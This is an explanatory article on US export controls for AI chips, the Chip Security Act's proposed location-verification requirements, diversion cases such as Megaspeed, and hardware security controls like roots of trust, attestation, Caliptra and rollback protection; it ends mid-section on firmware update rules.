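# Minimum cybersecurity standards for AI chips and their interaction with export controls

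## AI chips, export controls and what a security standard would add

A minimum cybersecurity standard for AI chips is a proposed legal requirement that data-centre processors built for AI work have a fixed set of security properties before their makers can sell or export them. The United States has no such standard in force. It does have export controls, which restrict who may receive the chips, and a bill close to passage, the Chip Security Act, would require exporters to verify where their chips have gone. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) lists the Act among three export-control bills in the House's final version of the annual defence bill. The Act is mainly about locating chips, and whether it would also make them harder to break into is a separate question. The phrase "chip security" covers both, which causes much confusion.

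### The chip and the machine around it

An AI chip performs very large numbers of multiplications and additions at once, which is most of the work of training or running a neural network. The best-known examples are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100, the later H200 and the Blackwell family, which includes the B300. Data centres usually buy GPUs already installed in servers. A server typically contains eight GPUs, memory, network cards, power supplies, and one or two ordinary processors that run the operating system. Companies such as Super Micro and Gigabyte buy the GPUs from Nvidia and build the servers, so a chip has often changed hands at least once before it reaches the company that will use it.

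Several layers of software control this hardware. Firmware, stored on the device itself, starts the chip, sets its clock speeds and handles its errors. The driver, a program in the server's operating system, sends work to the GPU and collects the results. The management controller is a separate small computer on the server's main board, with its own firmware and usually its own network connection. An administrator or an intruder can use it to restart the server, read its temperatures or replace its firmware remotely, even while the main processors are off. Reinstalling the operating system may remove an intruder who has taken it over, but not one who has taken over the firmware or the management controller, which run beneath the operating system and which most security tools do not check. A standard that covered only the chip itself would not address these attacks.

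A root of trust is the small protected part of a chip that holds its secret keys and checks all other code before it runs. Typically, the manufacturer stores the chip's first instructions in read-only memory and burns a key, or a fingerprint of one, into fuses, so that nobody can change either after the chip leaves the factory. When the chip powers on, those instructions load the next piece of firmware, compute its hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the input changes) and test it against the manufacturer's digital signature. If the signature is valid, that piece runs and checks the next one in the same way. If not, the chip does not run it. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, gives the example of the Secure Enclave in Apple's phones and laptops, which lets only legitimate firmware and operating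 systems run. The scheme has two obvious weaknesses. A flaw in the read-only code lasts as long as the chip does, and anyone who steals the manufacturer's signing key can make any firmware look genuine.

Attestation reports the result of those checks to a verifier outside the machine. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, which stops an attacker from replaying an old answer. The chip combines that number with the hashes of the firmware it has started, signs them with a private key that never leaves the root of trust, and returns the result. The verifier then checks the signature against a certificate from the manufacturer and compares the hashes with a list of firmware the manufacturer has approved. According to CNAS, Google uses hardware of this kind to confirm remotely that chips in its data centres remain uncompromised. A valid attestation identifies the chip and its firmware,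 but it does not show where the chip is or rule out an attacker exploiting a bug in approved firmware.

### How the export controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs export controls on commercial goods with military uses. Its rules cover three kinds of movement. An export takes an item out of the United States, a reexport moves it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its user or its use within a single foreign country. A Malaysian company may therefore need permission to give a server to another company in Malaysia. According to CNAS, the controls on AI chips also cover chips made abroad if they exceed certain performance levels and either contain American components or were built with American tools or software. The exporter must apply to BIS for a licence for any movement that falls under the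 controls, and BIS may attach conditions to it.

Two classes on the BIS control list matter most here. Class 3A090 covers the chips, and class 4A090 covers computers and other assemblies that contain them. The main test for 3A090 is a number called total processing performance (TPP), which BIS defined in its October 2023 rule as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second, and bit length is the size of the numbers it processes. The formula includes a 2 because engineers count each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Advertised speeds already count both, so the result is the advertised speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length. The fastest H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. At 16 bits it runs half as fast, so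 the result is the same. Only the "dense" speed counts; Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high that relies on skipping zeros in the data.

The top tier of 3A090 covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold, and the older A100's is just above it at 4,992. The tier also covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance per square millimetre is high enough. Nvidia's H20, designed for China, has a TPP of about 2,370, just under a lower threshold of 2,400 in the same rule. The thresholds have plainly shaped the products, which matters when counting smuggled chips.

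*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security scheduled for publication on 19 November, adds a licence requirement for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, on the ground that these countries present an above-normal risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting conditions. The rule also restricts shipments to foreign data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China. This provision covers remote access, which involves no smuggling because the chip stays at its declared destination and the customer logs in from abroad.

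BIS cannot see where a chip goes after it is sold. Exporters screen buyers against the Entity List, the agency's list of blacklisted organisations, but CNAS points out that a smuggler can set up a shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it and add it to the list. Writing from an engineering perspective, Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the controls on 3A090 and 4A090 items depend on someone being able to verify the end user after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either.

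### How many chips get through

Diversion is the illegal movement of an exported chip to an unauthorised destination, user or use. Its existence is no longer in dispute. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The number of chips diverted is much less certain.

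The largest figures have the least support. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, reports that over 1 million "intentionally downgraded" Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022. It credits unnamed analysts and gives no method. The total may also include legal sales, because Nvidia made its downgraded models to sell to China lawfully and could do so for parts of that period. CSIS also reports an allegation that the Chinese firm Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies. If true, that is a serious failure of export control, but a location check inside exported Nvidia products would not have caught it, because TSMC made the chips for a customer it had misidentified.

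Counts from individual cases are smaller but more reliable, because someone has tried to trace particular machines. *64 Nvidia B300 servers routed through Japan for smuggling into China* (Morales, 2026) draws on indictments in Taiwan. The authorities intercepted 56 of the 64 servers because of problems with the documents, and 8 got through. Morales puts the number of servers that reached China at 74, worth $4 million to $5 million each, which is roughly 600 chips at the usual eight per server. In an earlier case described by CNAS, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips through a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China. In another case, a server with banned Nvidia chips turned up in Shanghai, and its manufacturer, Gigabyte, said it had shipped the machine to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte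 says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026).

Cases like these give a minimum count of schemes to evade export controls, though an indictment is still only an accusation. They can't show how common evasion is, because nobody knows how many schemes went unnoticed. The Malaysian data centre passed a physical inspection because the chips were there that day. A weekly check would have been harder to fool, which is the basic argument for building one into the chip.

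### The Megaspeed case

The case that pushed Congress to act concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) puts its reported purchases of Nvidia hardware since 2023 at $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion, including more than 136,000 GPUs. The purchase figures don't show where the machines are now, and investigators are trying to determine how many, if any, went on to China.

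US investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company the following month. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia hardware after that (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Both accounts can be true, because Nvidia sells largely through other firms. Huang told senators that diversion probably came from leakage at Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer" (quoted in Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). If he is right, a manufacturer's decision to cut off a buyer does little on its own to stop chips from reaching that buyer.

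On 23 November 2026 BIS filed a rule that put Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on the Entity List. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that US firms now need a licence to sell them goods, software or technology, and that BIS usually refuses to grant one. BIS's stated reason was a "significant risk" that the seven companies were taking part in diverting advanced chips or would do so in future, according to *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which quotes the rule. BIS did not state that any diversion had occurred.

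Two weeks later, the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against Shuwei Shao, a Chinese electronics executive, alongside two men it had already charged in March, one of them a co-founder of Super Micro (*Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). It alleges that Shao used his companies as a front to order servers for Megaspeed and customers in China, and that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military. One of the three is awaiting trial and two are fugitives. A fourth man, a broker prosecutors charged in March, signed a plea agreement in September, according to *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026).

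Megaspeed is not a defendant, and The Business Times reports that it has denied wrongdoing. Oreskovic notes that the charges do not accuse Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, of direct involvement. Huang stated in writing that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. EconoTimes' *Meeks Says NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Acknowledged Chip Diversion to China* (2026) contrasts this with a congressman's account that Huang acknowledged diversion under oath. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because the acknowledgement concerned some Nvidia chips and the written statement concerned one customer.

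Prosecutors value the servers in the wider alleged scheme at about $2.5 billion, but that figure can't be reliably converted into a chip count without knowing which servers changed hands and at what price. It would buy about 70,000 chips at the average price of Megaspeed's reported purchases, roughly $35,000 per GPU, but 5,000 or fewer at the prices in the Taiwanese cases.

### Two meanings of chip security

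A data-centre operator considers a chip secure if it protects its owner from outsiders who would steal the AI model running on it, plant code in its firmware or shut it down. For an official at BIS, a chip is secure if the exporter or the government can check where it is after the sale. The owner's security engineers trust the people in the building and guard against attacks from the network, but an official worried about diversion has to suspect the people in the building, because they may be the smugglers.

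A law meant to stop chip diversion needs the same root of trust and attestation that protect an honest owner. Suppose a chip answers a location query with a signed message. If its holder can extract the signing key, a computer in Kuala Lumpur can keep answering for a chip that left for Shenzhen months ago. If the holder can load altered firmware, the chip may sign whatever it receives. These protections must also be stronger for a location check than for an honest owner, because a state-backed smuggling network has ample resources and physical access to the chip. CNAS warns that makers of commercial security hardware do not usually design it to resist that kind of attacker.

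The aims also conflict. A chip that reports to an outside server gives intruders another connection to attack, and critics cited by CSIS argue that such "calling home" could enable surveillance or sabotage. Some operators keep their most sensitive machines off the internet, and a mandatory check-in would undo that precaution. Letting owners switch off the check would defeat its purpose, but without that option they must accept a function that someone else controls.

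Owners have some reason to worry. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a built-in way for officials to read private data. According to CSIS, foreign firms responded by marketing alternatives on privacy grounds. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, and Nvidia denied that any existed. CNAS accepts the Clipper precedent but thinks good design can avoid repeating it, and offers Apple's Secure Enclave as the model. The example is fair but slightly awkward, because the Enclave protects the phone's owner very well partly by letting Apple, rather than the owner, decide which operating systems count as legitimate.

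CSIS notes that the Chip Security Act prohibits any feature that could degrade cybersecurity. However, the bill does not list the security properties that a chip must have. An inspector would find it hard to judge whether a new mechanism has weakened a chip when no rule states how secure the chip should have been.

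## What the Chip Security Act requires

The Chip Security Act consists mostly of orders to the Commerce Department, which includes BIS. Commerce must study ways of detecting diverted chips, choose among them and require exporters to use them, all within a year of the Act becoming law. Congress has left most of the technical details to those decisions, so the Act does not specify what a chip must be able to do.

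### From House bill to defence bill

Members of both parties backed the bill, which was introduced in the House on 15 May 2025 as H.R. 3447, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a bill-tracking page. Its supporters soon tried to pass it faster by attaching it to the defence authorisation bill, which Congress passes nearly every year and to which members attach unrelated measures. The current defence bill, Rogers's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a water-projects act and a forestry act. The amendments sent to the House Rules Committee (2025) include a version of the Chip Security Act dated 29 August 2025, but that attempt failed.

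The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act in spring 2026, and the Washington Examiner's editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act* supported it. By July, the Senate looked like the more likely route to passage. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from the Office of Senator Banks, reported that the Act and two other bills would go into the Senate manager's amendment, a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill put together. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over advanced chip exports, and the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

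The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. The chip measures were probably not in it. In late August, three conservative groups, including American Compass, wrote to House leaders asking them to include the measures in the final text. *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) described the three bills as attached to the Senate's version at that point.

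On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of more than 4,000 pages that combines its own June bill with the House's July bill. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the text includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote within days. The House Rules Committee was due to take it up on 9 December, with final votes in both chambers to follow, according to *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish digest relaying the South China Morning Post. As of 9 December there was no report that either chamber had passed the negotiated bill, and the Chip Security Act was not law.

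The clauses below come from the text of 28 June 2026, which *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) proposed adding to the House bill. The December wording may differ. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that negotiators had softened the MATCH Act, and they may have changed the Chip Security Act too.

### Which chips it covers

The June text defines its scope by classes on the export control list: 3A090 (AI chips), 4A090 (computers that contain them), and 5A002.z and related classes whose codes end in ".z". BIS uses the .z codes for products that belong elsewhere on the list but are fast enough to count as AI hardware. Class 5A002, for example, is for encryption equipment, so without 5A002.z the Act might not cover an AI server with strong encryption built in.

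The text also covers "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" items. Nvidia has already designed a chip, the H20, that falls just under a BIS threshold, and Commerce could argue that such a chip is substantially similar to one just above it. The text has no test for similarity, so a manufacturer could dispute that.

Three groups of products are exempt:

- chips and computers that nobody designed or marketed for data centres
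- ordinary central processors
- network switch chips whose main job is routing traffic

Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a total processing performance of about 5,300, above the 4,800 threshold for the top tier of 3A090. The Act would still not cover it, because Nvidia designed and sells it for personal computers. A company could not avoid the Act by relabelling a data-centre chip, because the Act applies to chips that are either designed or marketed for data centres.

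The Chip Security Act is unclear about which products it covers. Its definition of a covered product refers to data-centre use in general, but a separate clause exempts anything not designed or marketed for *artificial intelligence* data-centre use. The maker of a processor sold to weather centres for simulations could claim that exemption. Commerce must keep adjusting the definition, so it could settle the question by regulation.

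Companies that only fabricate chips are exempt from the mechanism requirements. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips to Nvidia's designs, would not have to build in a mechanism, but a company that designs and makes its own chips, such as Intel, would.

### What counts as a chip security mechanism

Commerce must require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered product that is exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether the product has gone illegally to a destination of concern. A destination of concern is any country under a US arms embargo, including China, or any other country Commerce adds.

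This is narrower than the general idea of diversion. A company that moved servers from Malaysia to Thailand without a required licence would break the export rules, but the mechanism would not have to detect the move unless Commerce had named Thailand. The requirement also leaves out remote access. In its preliminary study, Commerce must look for ways to tell whether somebody has illegally diverted or accessed a chip, but the requirement that follows mentions only diversion. The mechanism would therefore not have to detect a blacklisted company renting a chip in Johor over the internet.

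The June text lists four kinds of mechanism, and a rule that accepted any one of them alone would fit the definition.

The simplest method is a periodic audit or inventory, in which someone goes to the approved data centre and counts the chips. The text sets no interval, and past cases show how an audit can fail. In the Malaysian scheme that CNAS described, the chips left for China after the inspectors had seen them. The Washington Examiner recounts allegations that smuggling defendants staged dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels from one machine to another. An auditor who relied on labels could miss such a swap.

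Another option is a periodic attestation from a company, rather than from a chip, that it can account for all its chips. The attestation can come from a company headquartered in the United States, its subsidiary, or another entity that Commerce considers reliable. Commerce must first be satisfied that the American company or its subsidiaries have certified continuous and secure control over the chips, including during repair and disposal. The clause doesn't clearly apply that condition to the other "reliable" entities, which may be a drafting error. If the omission is intentional, a trusted foreign cloud company could qualify on easier terms than an American one such as Microsoft.

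Most of the public argument has been about one option, location verification by "ping", in which a trusted landmark server at a known place times the chip's replies to calculate the farthest away it could be. The Act calls for "secure" software or firmware to do this but does not define "secure".

Finally, Commerce may accept any other method, or combination of methods, that can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern. This could include techniques that nobody has proposed yet.

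Audits and company attestations require no new function in the chip, so a manufacturer could meet a rule based on them with a product whose firmware anyone could replace. This is an odd result for a law called the Chip Security Act, though it makes sense if the aim is to find missing servers as cheaply as possible.

Commerce may also set different requirements for different regions and parties, according to national security, foreign policy and the risk of diversion. For example, it could accept a yearly attestation from an American cloud company in Ireland but require weekly pings from a new reseller in Malaysia. This is one of the more sensible parts of the Act, since the known smuggling cases cluster around intermediaries in a few countries. However, it would give smugglers a reason to route orders through regions or parties with lighter requirements.

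### The timetable

All the deadlines run from the day the Act becomes law. The dates in the right-hand column assume that the president signs it on 31 December 2026.

| Time after enactment | Commerce's task | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | Begin the study of possible mechanisms, with their costs | 31 December 2026 |
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose | 29 July 2027 |
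| 270 days | Publish proposed regulations | 27 September 2027 |
| One year | Publish the final rule and impose the requirement | 31 December 2027 |
| Two years, then yearly for three years | Assess possible enhancements and report to Congress | End of 2028 to end of 2031 |
| Within two years of completing an assessment | Require enhanced mechanisms, if Commerce thinks them appropriate | By the end of 2030 for the first assessment |

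The May 2025 bill gave Commerce 180 days to impose the requirement. The version sent to the House Rules Committee that August extended the deadline to a year. The June text keeps the one-year deadline but adds the study and report that must come first.

The schedule is still tight, because Commerce would have only 95 days between proposing the regulations and finishing them. In that time it would have to consult chip companies, academics, and specialists in security and privacy, and take account of their views. The final rule and the requirement have the same deadline, with no transition period, so manufacturers would have to start work from the proposed version even though it could still change.

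Commerce may rely only on techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law, so nobody would have to invent a new one quickly. But a much better location check that became available six months later would probably have to wait for the first review of enhancements, two years in.

The June text also leaves open who has to comply. It requires Commerce to seek public comment on guidance to clarify which "categories of persons" the requirement covers. If a chip passes from Nvidia to a server maker, a reseller and a cloud company, any of the four might be responsible for the check. Commerce must also explain how the regulations would work in countries whose privacy or data-localisation laws restrict sending information abroad, and allow some flexibility there.

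Chips already abroad are another gap. The requirement applies when a product is exported, reexported or transferred, so it would not cover a server that left the United States in 2025 and has stayed with the same owner for the same use. An owner who later sold the server openly would trigger the requirement, but a smuggler would be unlikely to install a mechanism first. Megaspeed alone reportedly bought more than 136,000 GPUs, so the number of older machines is considerable.

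### Failed checks, the register and penalties

Under the June text, the final rule "may include" a duty for exporters to report failed checks to BIS. An earlier version used "includes", which would have made the duty compulsory. If the final rule omits it, an exporter who finds that 40 of the 500 chips in a Jakarta data centre have stopped responding would have no duty under the Act to tell anyone.

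If Commerce did impose the duty, an exporter would have to report whenever a mechanism failed to *confirm* that a chip had not been diverted, even with no evidence that it had. Commerce would allow a reasonable time for repairs first, since a lost signal could mean a broken network cable rather than a theft. Reportable failures would include evidence of tampering, such as attempts to disable or spoof the check. The text neither specifies what BIS must do with a report nor automatically suspends the buyer's licences, so BIS would have to decide each case under its existing powers.

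The Act would also let Commerce keep a register of each covered chip's location and current user. To fill it, Commerce could demand information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips. TSMC might therefore have to supply data, even though it would have no duty to build in a mechanism. Commerce could also verify the ownership and location of chips already exported, which would partly make up for the gap in the main requirement.

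BIS currently loses track of a chip after its sale. A working register would let an investigator use a serial number on a server in Shanghai to look up the last recorded owner. It is unclear whether Commerce would keep one, because the clause allows it to but sets no deadline.

Any violation of the Act would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute authorizing the BIS controls. A person who wilfully violates that law faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction, so a company that shipped $50 million of servers without the required mechanism could owe $100 million.

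The June text also incorporates two procedural sections of the 2018 law. One keeps confidential much of the information that companies submit. The other exempts export-control decisions from the usual federal rules on public comment and court review. Commerce would still have to consult, because the Chip Security Act separately requires it to. But a manufacturer that thought the final rule was technically unsound would have much less chance of overturning it in court than with an ordinary regulation.

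### The waiver

Each year Commerce must assess how foreign chips compete with American ones. It can waive any of the Act's requirements, but only after consulting the State, Defense and Energy Departments and reaching three conclusions:

- The mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness.
- They are inconsistent with US national security interests.
- Commerce's other export-control powers have not dealt with the problems caused by a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the Act's requirements.

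Thirty days before using the waiver, Commerce must also send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis in support of it.

All three conditions have to hold. A chipmaker that had merely lost sales to a foreign rival would not qualify, even if it could prove the loss. The third condition is especially demanding, because Commerce would have to show that it had tried everything else in the 2018 law and that none of it was enough. But a waiver would have no expiry date, and Congress would have no special power to block it.

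Commerce may not need the waiver, because the June text makes it impose the requirement only "to the extent consistent with" the recommendations in its own report to Congress. If the department disliked location checks, it could recommend yearly attestations, impose those, and comply with the statute. It must recommend mechanisms that "would effectively detect diversion and smuggling", which limits its choice somewhat. But under the same sentence, the mechanisms must also be feasible, cost-effective and good for American technology leadership, and Commerce would have wide discretion in balancing these criteria. It would therefore consider industry's objections about cost and foreign competition while writing its recommendations, months before anyone had to ask for a waiver.

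### What the Act rules out, and what it leaves unsaid

The June text ends its main provisions with six rules of construction, which are instructions on how to read a statute. Three of them set four limits on what Commerce has to require:

- Commerce need not require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's function. The examples are a kill switch, which disables a chip remotely, and geofencing, which stops it working outside a permitted area.
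- It need not require anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity.
- It need not mandate a location check that requires physical changes to hardware.
- It need not apply any requirement to chips in the United States.

The remaining rules exempt companies that only fabricate chips, exempt products not meant for AI data centres, and preserve the government's other enforcement powers.

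Under each rule, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct" Commerce to take the step in question. Commerce therefore need not take it, but the rule does not forbid it. CSIS describes the Act as prohibiting features that could degrade cybersecurity, which is a fair account of its purpose but overstates the June wording. If Commerce believed the 2018 law already let it attach a geofencing condition to a particular export licence, the rule preserving its other powers would support it. A company could respond that Congress had named kill switches and geofencing as things it did not want. The company would probably have the better case against a general regulation under this Act, but a weaker one against a condition on a single licence.

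In practice, the Act provides only for detection. A chip found in Shenzhen would keep working, and the government would respond by pursuing the people who sold or moved it.

The rule on hardware spares manufacturers from having to redesign their chips, which takes years, but it also means that a mandatory location check must rely on whatever key storage and firmware protection the chip already has. If a model stores its keys insecurely, an update can improve the software around them but can't change the hardware. The rule covers only location checks, so it would not clearly prevent Commerce from asking for tamper-resistant hardware for another purpose, though the Act does not direct Commerce to do so.

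None of these rules sets a minimum cybersecurity standard. The rule against undermining a chip's cybersecurity compares the chip with its own earlier condition, so a chip that was already insecure passes easily. Suppose two chips receive the same location software, but one runs only firmware signed by the manufacturer and the other runs any firmware. Both comply because the new software has not undermined the cybersecurity of either. Yet the second chip's replies are very weak evidence of its location, because its holder can install firmware that reports a false one.

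The June text has places where Commerce could start to build a standard, most directly in its review of enhancements. In that review, Commerce must examine methods of preventing tampering and "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips, along with their effect on performance and the new vulnerabilities they might introduce. It must also estimate what it would cost an adversary to defeat each method at scale. That estimate would help someone drafting a standard because it expresses security as a number that others can dispute. In developing any enhanced requirements, Commerce must give priority to reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks. But the review comes two years after enactment, and Commerce may then decide to require nothing.

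Commerce could also base security standards on the phrase "reliable verification" in the main requirement. It would have good technical grounds to decide that a ping is reliable only if the chip protects its signing key and refuses altered firmware, and it could write both conditions into the first rule. But the conditions would apply only where Commerce required pings. A data centre that Commerce allowed to rely on audits instead could go on running chips with neither protection.

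## Choosing the threats and the minimum security controls

The drafters of a minimum standard must decide how secure a chip needs to be, which depends on who might attack it. A chip that resists a remote hacker may still reveal its cryptographic keys to someone with physical access. Nobody knows how to protect a chip from every conceivable attacker, so a minimum standard can require protection against only some of them.

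### Five attackers

A remote intruder attacks over the network, perhaps through the management controller, to copy AI models or plant code in the firmware. A hostile tenant rents time on a shared chip and tries to read other customers' data. A supplier's insider works for a company that designs, makes or signs something in the chip, and can copy secrets before anyone buys the chip. A smuggler has the chip itself and wants it to return false answers. A state laboratory can do everything a smuggler can, and can also open the chip's package and work on the circuits inside.

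Ansari sorts attackers by their resources. Companies evading the rules would mostly look for weak firmware checks. Well-funded groups could add physical attacks, such as power analysis and voltage glitching, using equipment that anyone can buy. Power analysis recovers a secret key from tiny changes in the current a chip draws while using the key. Voltage glitching briefly disturbs the power supply, timed to make the chip skip an instruction such as the one that rejects a bad signature. States could also use focused ion beams, which cut and rebuild individual connections on a chip.

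For export controls, the number to watch is the cost of the attack per chip:

cost per chip = one-off cost ÷ number of chips + cost of repeating the attack on each chip

A drafter should worry most about attacks that work on every chip once someone has found them, such as a flaw in read-only code, a stolen signing key or a secret that a whole product line shares, because the cost of finding them can be spread over many chips. The 2,400 chips in the Malaysian smuggling case can illustrate this with invented attack costs. A software flaw that cost $1 million to find and nothing to reuse would add about $420 to the price of each chip. If a laboratory had to extract a key from every chip at $50,000 each, the attack would cost more than the chips themselves, based on the average of roughly $35,000 per chip that Megaspeed reportedly paid.

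*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes chips that stop working without a renewed licence, also defines its threat by scale, aiming to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. The main adversary is a clandestine project with about $1 billion, and the harder case is a state that attacks its chips openly. The small features on the most advanced chips help the design somewhat, because most common ion-beam tools cannot resolve them.

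Ansari thinks that even a state could not afford to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one, and that the greater danger from states is a backdoor inserted at a supplier, which would affect a whole production run. He therefore recommends tamper evidence rather than perfect tamper-proofing, modeled on the UN's nuclear inspections. A country may be able to break into its own chips, but an inspector will be able to tell. This is a reasonable aim for a treaty, but it fits smuggling less well because American inspectors will not examine chips in Shenzhen. For a smuggled chip, a verifier must be able to detect tampering remotely, for example because the chip can no longer produce a particular signature.

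*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) addresses a higher level of threat, with operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. But it is meant for AI laboratories, where the owner is on the defenders' side and can add guards, shielded racks and a rule that nobody enters alone. An exported chip has none of these advantages. The draft's list of features that laboratories should demand when they buy AI chips is more useful here, and it overlaps heavily with the controls below.

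| Attacker | Typical attack | Main controls | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder | Replaces firmware over the network | Secure boot, rollback protection, patching | Exploiting flaws in approved firmware |
| Hostile tenant | Reads another customer's data on a shared chip | Memory isolation, patching | Inferring data from timing or shared circuits |
| Supplier's insider | Copies device secrets or signs malicious firmware | Secrets generated inside the chip, owner's second signature, attestation | Certifying a fake chip; hiding a backdoor in the design |
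| Smuggler | Extracts the key, loads old or altered firmware, opens a debug port | Unique device key, secure boot, rollback protection, debug locks, tamper response | Moving an unaltered chip |
| State laboratory | Opens the package and reads or edits circuits | Unique device key, tamper response | Slow attacks on small numbers of chips |

None of these controls stops someone from putting an unaltered chip on a plane. They only make its answers believable.

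### A key that only one chip has

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* is the most detailed public design for a root of trust in data-centre chips. It is open source, and chipmakers can build it into their own processors. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia founded the project in 2022, according to the Microsoft blog post *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025).

In Caliptra, each chip gets a random number called the unique device secret, which the factory burns into fuses in encrypted form. When the chip powers on, dedicated circuits decrypt the secret, derive the chip's factory identity key from it and erase the decrypted copy. Software can request signatures made with this key but cannot read it.

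The chip then derives a new secret for each stage of firmware:

next secret = HMAC(current secret, hash of the next firmware)

HMAC is a standard function whose output nobody can predict without knowing its secret input. Any change to the firmware changes the next secret and the signing key derived from it, so altered firmware cannot sign as the original. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, publishes this scheme as DICE, and a standard could cite it directly.

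Because every chip has its own secret, a laboratory that extracts one chip's secret learns nothing about the secrets in other chips. The factory is the weak point. Caliptra allows the secret to come from the chip's own random-number generator, an outside machine or both. An outside machine could keep a copy, so a standard should require the chip's own generator to contribute. Even then, an insider could intercept the chip's request for a certificate and substitute their own key. The manufacturer would then certify a chip that does not exist, and an ordinary computer could use the key to impersonate it. CHIPS Alliance advises chipmakers to analyse this risk for their own production lines.

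Caliptra also gives owners a defence against someone who copied the secret in the factory. An owner can burn fresh random numbers into two 16-byte slots, and the chip mixes them into a second identity that the thief can't reproduce. For export control, though, the owner may be the smuggler. An exporter could fill one slot before shipping and register the resulting identity. But if the buyer later filled the other slot, the identity would change and the exporter would have to register the chip again. A standard would need to specify who fills the slots and when.

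All this requires silicon, because a firmware update can't add fuses or a hiding place for the secret.

### Signed firmware with no way back

Secure boot blocks firmware that the manufacturer did not sign, but it accepts older signed releases even if they have flaws. A release from two years ago still has a valid signature, so an attacker can reinstall it and exploit a known flaw.

Rollback protection uses a security version number to stop attackers from installing older firmware with known flaws. The manufacturer raises the number whenever a release fixes a serious flaw, and the chip stores the lowest acceptable number in fuses, which can't be changed back. If version 7 fixes a flaw in version 6, a chip that has recorded a minimum of 7 will refuse version 6 even though its signature is valid. Manufacturers can leave the number unchanged for ordinary releases, so customers can still return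 to an earlier release if an update slows their work.

Rollback protection depends on how the chip is configured. CHIPS Alliance's specification for the chip's read-only code provides 128 fuse bits for the version number and one more bit that disables the rollback check. A chip with that bit set supports rollback protection but doesn't enforce it. Caliptra includes the bit in the measurements it signs, so a verifier can at least tell whether it is set. A standard should require exported chips to leave it unset.

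A larger gap is that the minimum rises only when someone installs newer firmware, so a smuggler with a flawed version can keep it by never updating. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, suggest that a chip could stop operating unless its owner installs an update about every three months. That would work, but it is uncomfortably close to a kill switch, which the Chip Security Act does not direct Commerce to require. A milder rule would let the chip keep running but, after a grace period, treat any answer from outdated firmware as a failed check.

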